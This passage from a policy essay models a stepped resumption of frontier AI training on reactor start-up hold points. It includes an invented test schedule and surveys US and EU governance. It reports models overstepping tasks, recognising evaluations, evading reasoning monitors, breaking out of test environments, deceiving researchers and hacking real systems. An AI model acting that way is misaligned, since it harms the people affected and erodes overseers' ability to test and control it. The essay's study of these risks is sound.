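The developer and the authority would also agree on a fixed list of tests before the run. If the developer could choose the tests afterwards, it could leave out any that the model had failed. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US framework, points out that there are no agreed ways to test for self-improvement, loss of control, or even help with biological and chemical weapons. Under that framework, a government centre would develop the tests later, together with the companies it would be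 measuring.

The first list would therefore be provisional. Evaluators could improve it between runs, but they should keep the old tests to compare results. They should also try each new test on the last accepted model to get a baseline. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that tests for dangerous capabilities can miss unknown dangers. They suggest using a broad set of tests to adjust compute limits as training becomes more efficient. A broad set would help here too, because an unexpected jump in an apparently harmless skill could be the first sign that the developer had misunderstood its model.

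### Limits, decisions and the way back

Each dangerous capability would have two limits, as the strain in Vermont Yankee's steam lines did. At the lower one, the pause limit, the developer would stop training until an independent analysis justified continuing. At the higher one, the retreat limit, it would end the run and go back to the previous model. Both limits should be below the level that evaluators consider dangerous, since the tests may not bring out everything a model can do. The developer could propose changing either limit, but only by a method it had registered before the run, and only the authority could approve a looser limit.

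A named authority would approve each step. Scher and colleagues give this power to inspectors from two governments, while AI Futures Project would average the risk estimates of several independent assessors. That average would be useful evidence, but no one person would be accountable for it. In Canada, one official signs the consent for each regulatory hold point at Darlington. An AI authority could likewise sign its consent for each step and attach the assessors' estimates.

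As at a reactor, the developer could review routine checkpoints itself. The authority would decide whether a larger run could begin and whether anyone could use the finished model. That decision should cover use inside the company, where staff could already be using a model that nobody outside has seen to help build its successor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also recommends limiting the authority given to AI systems used in research and increasing oversight as they speed the research up.

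If a run went wrong, the developer would return to the last accepted model. It would stop using the new model and lock away its parameters for investigation only. If it could not explain what went wrong by a set deadline, it would have to delete the parameters. Entergy accepted a similar deadline at Vermont Yankee.

The countries would need a different fallback if the whole agreement collapsed. By then there would probably be many more chips than at the start of the halt, so a renewed race could move faster than the original one. In *AI 2040*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each could easily seize the other's chips. Each country would therefore have a reason to destroy its own chips if the deal ended.

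The authority would keep a public record of the forecasts, results and decisions, and of any tests the developer had postponed. A developer that didn't want to reveal its forecast before a run could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. It could release the forecast afterwards. Evaluators would still have to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

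### An invented schedule from C to 8C

Suppose C is 10^25 FLOP. At the speed and efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about 12 days for a run of C and about 94 days for a run of 8C. All the test results and limits below are invented.

Evaluators give each model 2,000 AI research tasks and count how many it completes without help. The pause limit is 48 percent and the retreat limit is 60 percent. Evaluators also run at least 1,000 trials to measure how often the model oversteps its assignment, for instance by opening files it was told to leave alone. For these trials, the pause limit is 1 percent and the retreat limit is 2 percent.

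Models trained with C/4, C/2 and C completed 10, 15 and 20 percent of the research tasks. The developer therefore expects each doubling to add 5 percentage points, give or take 3. Chance alone could shift a result by about 2 points.

| Run | Forecast for research tasks | Result | Trials with overstepping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | – | 20% | 0.6% | Accept as the starting point |
| 2C | 22 to 28% | 26% | 0.6% | Allow 4C |
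| 4C | 28 to 34% | 30% | 0.9%, or 0.7% after more trials | Hold, test again, then allow 8C |
| 8C | 32 to 38% | 45% | 0.8% | Return to the 4C model |

At 2C both results are as expected. The authority also looks ahead to 4C, where the forecast reaches 34 percent at most. That is well below the pause limit, so the authority allows the run. NRC inspectors once had to check that licensees looked ahead in a similar way before leaving a plateau.

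At 4C the research result is again within its forecast, but the model oversteps in 9 of 1,000 trials, just under the pause limit. Nine cases are too few to rely on, because a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent would produce nine or fewer about 7 percent of the time. The authority holds the next run and asks for 10,000 more trials, in which the model oversteps 70 times. The combined total is 79 in 11,000, and the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. The rate has hardly changed since the earlier runs, so the authority allows 8C on condition that the developer repeats the larger set of trials.

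It could also have asked the developer to train the behaviour out of the model first. Evaluators would then have needed new trials, because the model might have learned to pass the old ones without changing how it behaved elsewhere.

The 8C run stays within its forecasts throughout pretraining. When the model later practices on tasks, its research score jumps to 45 percent. That is still below the pause limit, so an authority that checked only the limits would let the developer continue. But the doubling from 4C to 8C added 15 points instead of 5. Another 15 would bring a 16C model to the retreat limit of 60 percent, though the developer no longer has a good reason to expect any particular score.

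The authority therefore refuses a larger run, and the developer goes back to using the 4C model. To find the cause, the developer trains another model with 4C but uses the later phase from the 8C run. If this model also scores far above 30 percent, the new training method probably caused the jump. The developer must then revise its forecasts for all model sizes and look for other capabilities that the method may have improved. If the score stays near 30 percent, the jump probably came from the larger scale, and the developer should take smaller steps from then on.

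### How large should each step be?

During a reactor's power ascension, each step adds the same amount of power, so each is smaller relative to what staff have already tested. Going from 25 to 50 percent doubles the power, but the next two steps multiply it by only 1.5 and 1.33. With the three doublings in this schedule, every training run is twice as large as any tested before, however close the model is to its limit.

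| Step | Reactor power | Multiplied by | Training compute | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 to 50% | 2 | C to 2C | 2 |
| Second | 50 to 75% | 1.5 | 2C to 4C | 2 |
| Third | 75 to 100% | 1.33 | 4C to 8C | 2 |

If each doubling of compute adds 5 points to a model's score, steps in the reactor's proportions would add 5, then 2.9, then 2.1 points. With each step, the developer would have less to forecast and would do less damage if its forecast were wrong.

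Smaller steps also take more compute and time. A developer could go from C to 8C by adding C each time, but this would take seven runs, while doubling would take three. If it trained every model from scratch, the seven runs would use 35C in total, compared with 14C for the three doublings. It could save some of this compute by continuing from an earlier checkpoint, but the tests and reviews would still take time.

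A reactor's designers know what full power is, so they can set the plateaus in advance. Nobody knows the equivalent for an AI model. A developer could instead base each step on the distance left to the pause limit, much as operators approaching criticality cover only half the remaining distance at a time. If d is the number of points left before the pause limit and g is the largest gain expected from a doubling, the developer could multiply its compute by no more than

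r = 2^(d/2g)

After the 4C run in the invented schedule, d is 18 and g is 8, so the rule allows the next run to use up to about 2.2 times as much compute, and a doubling is acceptable. After the 8C run, d is only 3. Even if another doubling added no more than 15 points, the rule would allow just 7 percent more compute. The developer would learn little from runs that close together, so it would do better to investigate the 15-point jump before training further.

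The rule depends on an accurate estimate of g. It allowed the doubling to 8C, which added nearly twice the largest gain the developer had expected. The half-distance rule for reactors has the same weakness when the first forecast is wrong. The authority might therefore also set a maximum step, perhaps 1.5, for any run larger than all previous ones.

A step of a given size in FLOP also has a larger effect as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold per year, six months of research makes the same compute about 1.7 times as effective. A developer that then doubled its compute would get the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute with the old methods. To keep the real step to a doubling, it could use only about 15 percent more FLOP than before.

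The daily increases in the older compute rules would avoid large steps almost entirely. But the thresholds would keep rising by default, with no plateau at which someone had to compare the results with a forecast before the next increase.

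## Does the technical comparison hold? Design, prediction, measurement and shutdown

The invented schedule from C to 8C treats a series of training runs like the plateaus of a reactor start-up. That makes sense only if four things are true of AI training that are roughly true of reactors:

1. Developers test the same machine at every step, up to a known maximum.
2. The results at one step are a good guide to the next.
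3. Evaluators can trust their measurements.
4. If a step goes wrong, developers can stop it and undo it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that the differences between the two technologies can be useful too, though critics often cite them as a reason not to compare the two. If a policy that worked for reactors would fail for AI, it helps to know why. So where one of these premises is false, the useful question is what a stepped resumption would need in its place.

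### One machine or a series of machines?

A reactor at 25 percent power has the same fuel, pumps and valves as it will have at 100 percent. Its designers fixed full power in advance and analysed accidents at that level. A training run of 8C produces a new set of parameters, often with newer methods and data, rather than pushing the 4C model harder. AI training has no equivalent full-power level at which anyone has analysed the result.

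The growth of reactor designs in the 1960s is a closer precedent, because each larger size was a new machine. NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, a history that continues into the 1970s, reports that General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, in 1963 that would produce 515 megawatts of electricity. Manufacturers were soon designing plants of 800 and then 1,000 megawatts, although all the operating experience came from plants of about 200 or less. This "design by extrapolation" came from coal-fired plants, where it had seemed to work since the early 1950s.

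Buyers also ordered larger reactors without waiting for operating results. Between the order for Oyster Creek and its first operation in 1969, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

The larger plants had a hazard that the small ones lacked. A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so a 200-megawatt plant produces about 600 megawatts of heat and a 1,000-megawatt plant about 3,000. The decay heat just after shutdown, at 7 percent of those figures, is 42 megawatts in the small plant and 210 in the large one.

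Experts had been confident that the containment building would hold even if a small reactor's core melted through its vessel. They lost that confidence as cores grew, partly because larger cores produced more decay heat and partly because manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that an accident could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed. From then on, protecting the public depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested. Even a perfect start-up at a small plant would not have revealed this problem with larger ones.

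The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) eventually limited new plants to 3,800 megawatts of heat, or roughly 1,300 of electricity, which was about the size of the largest designs at the time (*Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). The AEC wanted more standardized designs because constant changes were taking up more and more of its reviewers' time. It also wanted the industry to gain experience with large plants before building larger ones.

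In December 1973 the AEC extended the limit to all types of power reactor, in a revised guide that the NRC later inherited. The AEC would accept no applications for larger reactors before 1979, and it would review the performance of existing large plants before allowing any increase. The first plants of about 1,100 megawatts were only then starting up. The limit applied to new applications, not to large plants already under construction. The NRC formally withdrew the limit in its *Regulatory Guide* (2007), citing the experience gained since 1979. By then its staff had approved some designs above the limit.

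| | Starting one reactor | Building larger reactors, 1963–1973 | Training larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes at each step | The power of a finished plant | The design of the plant | The parameters, and often the method |
| Maximum | Set by the design and the licence | None until 1973 | None, unless an authority sets one |
| Evidence before the next step | Tests at the current level | Experience with much smaller plants | Whatever the rules require |

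Reactor designs grew by about 10 percent a year between 1965 and 1973, and the AEC decided that even at that pace, experience was lagging too far behind. *Certified Safe* estimates that training compute grew more than fourfold a year from 2017 to 2024. At that rate, developers would need less than seven months for an increase that took reactor designers eight years. Doubling megawatts and doubling FLOP are not equally dangerous, so these figures can't be used to calculate how long an AI authority should wait. They do suggest a wait closer to the years between reactor designs, or at least many months, than to the days or weeks that a reactor spends at a plateau.

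Some parts of AI development do resemble a single machine at rising power. Within one training run, a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through becomes the finished model after more training, and evaluators can test it before then. They would first need to put a copy through the later phases of training, because they would probably underestimate an unfinished model.

The resemblance is closer still after training, when the model's parameters stay fixed but its use can grow. People can run more copies, use more computation on each task, connect the model to more tools, or let it work longer without supervision. On this view, training a model is like building a reactor, and using it more is like raising the power. A developer could at first limit a new model to a few staff, give it no access to outside systems, and review the results before allowing more use. A stepped resumption should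 therefore include plateaus in the use of each model as well as gates between models.

An authority could also simply set a maximum, as the AEC did. A reactor's 100 percent is itself partly a legal figure, since the power level that counted as 100 percent at Vermont Yankee rose by a fifth. But Entergy first had to analyse the plant at the higher level, and nobody can yet analyse an AI model in a comparable way before it exists.

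### Forecasting a larger model

Operators approaching criticality have a measurement, 1/M, that must reach zero at the critical point. The nearest thing in AI is the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss for that token is −ln p, and developers average this over a large amount of text. When they increase the number of parameters and the training data together, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly

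L = E + A/C^α

Here C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A and α are constants that developers fit to smaller runs. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, this regularity let companies invest huge sums with a fair idea of what they would get.

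A model's loss is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 13.5 to 15 percent, and nobody could tell from that change whether the model can now break into a bank's computer systems. The essay reports that loss corresponds reasonably well to performance on useful tasks, but that models occasionally develop abilities nobody predicted.

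*Certified Safe* gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. GPT-2-XL, a model trained before 2020, scored 32.4 percent, where guessing would score 25. By 2024 the best models scored 90 percent, about as well as human experts. An evaluator with only the early scores would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

A smooth improvement in a model's underlying ability can produce a jump in its score. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step.

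| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

An evaluator who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes, then a sudden rise, as a model became more reliable at each step. Small errors in forecasting that reliability also compound. If a developer predicts a 95 percent success rate for each step, give or take 2 points, the chance of finishing a 20-step task could be anywhere from 23 to 54 percent.

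Evaluators can reduce this problem by scoring the steps separately, which gives them a figure that changes well before the danger arrives, as the count rate does in a subcritical core. Real tasks are messier, because a model may notice and correct its own mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. More importantly, physicists know where criticality is on their plot, but no theory gives the score at which a model could carry out a serious attack, so evaluators have to choose a limit by judgement.

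Harmful tendencies are even harder to extrapolate, because a change in training can alter them abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did. A forecast based on model size alone could not have predicted that drop. If the result is genuine, it was an improvement, but another change in training could raise the rate just as sharply without any increase in compute.

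Forecasts of how models will work can also be wrong about timing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is planning. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra relied less on this written reasoning, months earlier than the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. An authority that had counted on reading a model's reasoning at the next step could have much less to read.

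People can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation per task, so that it can reason for longer or make many attempts. If a model finds a way into a computer system in 5 percent of independent attempts, 50 attempts give it a 92 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so failed attempts matter little. None of this changes the model's parameters or its training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The essay on the pretraining frontier argues that such a cutoff may miss capabilities that come from reasoning during use.

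Reactor regulators allow for some uncertainty by requiring analysis at a slightly higher power than they permit. Under the AEC's revised guide, an applicant that wanted to run a reactor at 3,800 megawatts had to analyse it at 3,876. The extra 2 percent covered errors in measuring the power. Evaluators could test a model with more attempts, more computation and better tools than its users will have. They would need a far larger margin, perhaps a factor of ten or more, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

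The best reply to all this is that a stepped resumption can work with poor forecasts, as long as developers find the errors early and slow down in response. The AEC faced a similar situation with emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for the core of a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept that water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break.

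The apparatus differed so much from a real reactor that the tests could not show whether emergency cooling would fail in one. But nobody had expected the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations engineers were using for full-size plants. The AEC responded with interim requirements that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The AEC handled other parts of the matter badly, and at first tried to keep the results from the public and even from Congress, but its technical response is a reasonable one to copy. Tests on a small AI model may not show what a large one will do, but they can show that a forecasting method is wrong, and the authority can then reduce the permitted scale until developers have a better method.

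This reply assumes that evaluators would notice an error. The staff of Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor could see from their detectors that the designers' forecast was wrong. Evaluators can correct a bad forecast in the same way only if their own measurements are sound.

### Measuring something that can recognize a test

Reactor instruments can mislead people, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. AI testing has a further problem that reactor testing does not, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

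Evidence from 2026 suggests this problem is growing. Transformer reported that references to being evaluated appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also wrote down less of its reasoning, so it may have recognised evaluations even more often than those references indicate. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Astra before its release and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

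Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. In November, the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

One dispute shows how hard such results are to interpret. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves its success by obtaining a piece of text called a flag. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI placed a second flag in the software that runs the exercise, which a model could reach only by breaking out of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break out most of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation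 is contrived and that Astra could probably tell it was a test. In half of the cases, Astra discussed how it would be graded in its written reasoning.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in 200 trials. Evaluators can then be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below 1.5 percent. But if it recognized half of the trials as tests and might have behaved differently otherwise, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit doubles to 3 percent. If it recognized 190, the limit is 26 percent. If it recognized all of them, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Evaluators can count only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion, so they don't know which limit applies.

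The test results would look much the same whether or not Astra is better behaved than Sol. Astra may be better behaved, since a model can recognize a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else.

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, it has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may be holding back, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools. An evaluation gate can therefore justify stopping better than it can justify continuing, whereas a hold point has to justify both.

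Reactor practice offers some help with this, because regulators also have to judge people, who may behave better when watched. At Pilgrim, managers planned to watch less closely for a while to see how the crews normally worked. Evaluators could examine a model's behavior in real work at a low level of use, where it has no artificial scenario to recognize. This is another reason to have plateaus in use as well as in training. Observing ordinary work would not show how the model would behave in a rare situation with much more at stake, the kind many tests try to imitate.

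Engineers also check one kind of instrument against another. For example, they adjust neutron detectors to match a heat balance. A comparable check on an AI model would examine its internal calculations as well as its behaviour. Researchers could test such a method on the deliberately deceptive models from the restart condition. Until a method passes such a test, finding no problems at one step is weak grounds for taking the next.

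### Stopping a run and undoing a step

In some ways an AI training run is easier to stop than a reactor. When a developer shuts down the chips, the calculation ends, and the saved parameters have no equivalent of decay heat, which reactor fuel keeps producing after shutdown. The developer loses the progress made since the last checkpoint.

A reactor's operators always know where the core is, however. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 27 minutes. Deleting the developer's copy would not affect the stolen one, and an inspector could never be sure that no other copy existed. *Certified Safe* recommends regulating models from early in their development, partly because thieves can take a model long before its release.

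Even if a developer responded to a bad result at 8C by deleting every copy of that model and going back to the 4C model, some effects of the step would remain. Its staff would still know how they had trained the 8C model, and they might already have used it to make discoveries, write software or train other models.

Steps in a reactor start-up are not fully reversible either, even at low power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island never went beyond low-power testing. According to NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1992), it ran intermittently at up to 5 percent of full power between July 1985 and June 1987. Its fuel produced as much energy in that time as it would have in about two days at full power.

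Three years after the last test, the fuel still contained about 176,000 curies of radioactivity (one curie is 37 billion decays per second). Neutrons had also made the metal around the fuel radioactive, leaving 960 curies in the control rods and about 600 in the reactor vessel and its surroundings. Without shielding, the dose rate in parts of the vessel could have reached 100 roentgens an hour, enough to endanger someone's life within a few hours.

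Running at low power had nevertheless limited the damage, as it is meant to. Nine of the plant's systems were contaminated, but only slightly, and investigators found no radioactivity from the plant in the soil. The new owner expected to take the plant apart in 27 months, with up to about 650 workers. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards* (1992) estimates that the workers' doses for the whole job would total 190 person-rem, as much as 38 people would receive in a year at a limit of 5 rem each.

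*Shoreham decommissioning and license termination* reports that the decommissioning finished ahead of schedule and within budget, and that Shoreham was the first large commercial plant licensed by the NRC to have its licence terminated. So the step could in a sense be undone, but only by dismantling a plant that had never entered service.

In 1985, New York's governor and Suffolk County asked a federal appeals court to halt the low-power testing, arguing that the plant might never get permission to run at full power. They also warned that once the tests were over, no court could give them a useful remedy. In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit agreed that testing would be "an irreversible change from the status quo" but did not think the change serious enough to count as irreparable harm, and it refused to stop the tests. In March 1987 the court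 dismissed their challenge as moot because the testing had taken place, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987).

The owner had also argued that early tests would train its staff and reveal problems, but the judges replied that these benefits depended on the plant eventually reaching full power. Before allowing the first run of a stepped resumption of AI training, an authority should similarly ask whether it would be willing to approve the later runs if the results were good. If not, developers would gain little from the first run, except perhaps some research results, and would have created a model that someone could steal. The run would also weaken the case of anyone who opposed it, since a court or a government can prevent a model from being trained but can do much less once it exists.

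Testing can itself cause harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Evaluators had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions.

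In these incidents, the models treated real systems as part of a test and did damage they might otherwise have avoided. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. Training a model to expect tests everywhere could make it more likely to mistake real systems for tests.

OpenAI has had a similar problem. It based its test of whether models exceed their permitted target on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The risk also grows with each step, because a model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape the test environment. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, possibly including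 the evaluators' own network, and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Chernobyl 4 also exploded during a test. Reactor engineers reduce this risk by testing protective equipment before they rely on it. AI evaluators could do the same with the barriers around a model. Before they put each new model on the test network, someone outside the test team could check that the network has no route to the internet, and a weaker model could try to escape. The evaluators would need to strengthen these checks at every step. A developer that kept the same test network from C to 8C would make the same mistake as the reactor manufacturers of the 1960s, who enlarged their cores without enlarging the containment to match.

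## Does the institutional comparison hold? Regulators, rivals and the cost of waiting

A stepped resumption would need more than good forecasts and sound measurements. Someone must have the power to refuse the next training run, developers must be able to withstand the delay, and the rules must hold up under pressure to go faster. Nuclear regulation has met these conditions often enough for start-up testing to work. AI governance in December 2026 has only some of what is needed.

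### Who can refuse a training run?

A company needs a licence to operate a reactor, so a regulator doesn't have to prove a plant is dangerous to keep it shut. The NRC also judges plants against detailed standards and stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they can watch the work instead of relying on the company's reports.

Those standards took decades to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, recount that Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The study that introduced numerical estimates of the likelihood and consequences of severe reactor accidents came out in 1975. It overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it four years later. Regulators licensed many reactors before anyone could estimate their risks well. An AI authority could also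 begin with imperfect standards, as long as it could refuse to approve a step when the evidence was unclear.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Its power to refuse lets it insist on proper tests, and the results can justify a refusal. A company that will need many approvals also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. In a stepped resumption, a developer that hid a bad result at 2C would face the same officials again at 4C.

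The European Union has part of such a system. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to start a training run. If the Commission kept the finished model off the EU market, the developer could still use it internally or sell it elsewhere.

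The American position is stranger. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The legal publication Just Security notes that the order disclaims mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have imposed without authority from Congress. Yet that same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Under government pressure, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted.

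An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) and *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reached much the same conclusion.

The US government can stop a release, at least for a while, but has published no standard for doing so. It reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". A company can't prepare for a test when it doesn't know the limits. At Darlington, the CNSC could answer within days because OPG knew months ahead which documents it had to deliver.

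*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors, form internal monitoring teams and announce plans for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If each company writes its own standards, its auditor may be able to judge only whether the company followed them.

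Congress could go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the model | What the government could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer; the Commission may also evaluate | Access to the European market |
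| US framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Government review before release | Formally nothing; in practice, release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent organizations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organizations | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Release of a model, and growth beyond set bounds |

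The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reactor practice. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, much like resident inspectors, and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include computing power. The Act is the only one of the three proposals that could support a ceiling on training.

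But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would increase eightfold in that time, enough to go from C to 8C in the invented schedule. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. A separate House bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. Such powers are more like a scram than a hold point, because they stop nothing until an official recognizes the danger and acts.

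Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think American courts would probably accept a real hold point if Congress passed a law. They expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. They see slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle, because developers may make a rule obsolete before an agency finishes writing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a hold point in the developer's hands

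Until there is such a law, developers make most of these decisions themselves. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

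The developer controlled this hold point, and it worked. A refusal is better evidence that a hold point can stop work than the unbroken run of approvals at Darlington 4 and Flamanville 3.

However, OpenAI could wait without much harm to its business. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. It also had reason to expect trouble from the government if it released a model with known problems. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a rival were ahead, its money were running out and nobody outside were watching.

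OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether earlier models passed only narrowly. The company withheld the model from release only after training it, when it could already be stolen or used internally. A stepped resumption would need a hold before the training run.

Twelve days before OpenAI's announcement, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let the government, instead of the companies, set binding standards. They also asked for independent evaluations before companies deploy models, including for internal use. One sponsor of the SAFE AI Act likewise says in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". The nuclear industry is a partial counterexample,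 since American operators decide for themselves when to raise power beyond each test plateau. But they do so under a licence that the NRC can suspend, and with its inspectors on site.

### Does approval regulation suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug regulation would work for AI. Drug regulators know what the product is, who makes it and most of what can go wrong, and drugs are hard to develop in secret. The same is largely true of reactors. An AI model is harder to define, because people can change it after approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Some of its dangers have no known probability, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests with the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

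They do not call any of this impossible. If only a few large companies can afford frontier training, a regulator can keep track of them, and data centre owners can notice very large runs. Resuming in steps also makes it somewhat easier to define what is being regulated, because the rules apply to training runs, which have a start date, a location and a measurable size. Changes made after training would still need their own rules.

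The authority would also need a large staff. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even a well-staffed regulator has trouble enforcing promises once it has given its approval. For drugs approved in 2008, companies committed to 85 follow-up studies and had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments five years later. The deferred work at Darlington 4 has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An AI authority should therefore be reluctant to let a developer postpone a test until after the next run.

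*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, partly because there are so few frontier models to regulate. It takes aircraft certification as its main example, noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. But *Certified Safe* also lists five difficulties:

- Developers may use models internally without permission.
- Regulators would need a complete list of safety requirements.
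- They would need reliable experiments for testing each one.
- A compute threshold may be a poor way to pick out the dangerous models.
- The process could slow American companies down.

Better evaluations would help with the second and third, but a regulator would need access to the company's computers to catch unauthorized internal use.

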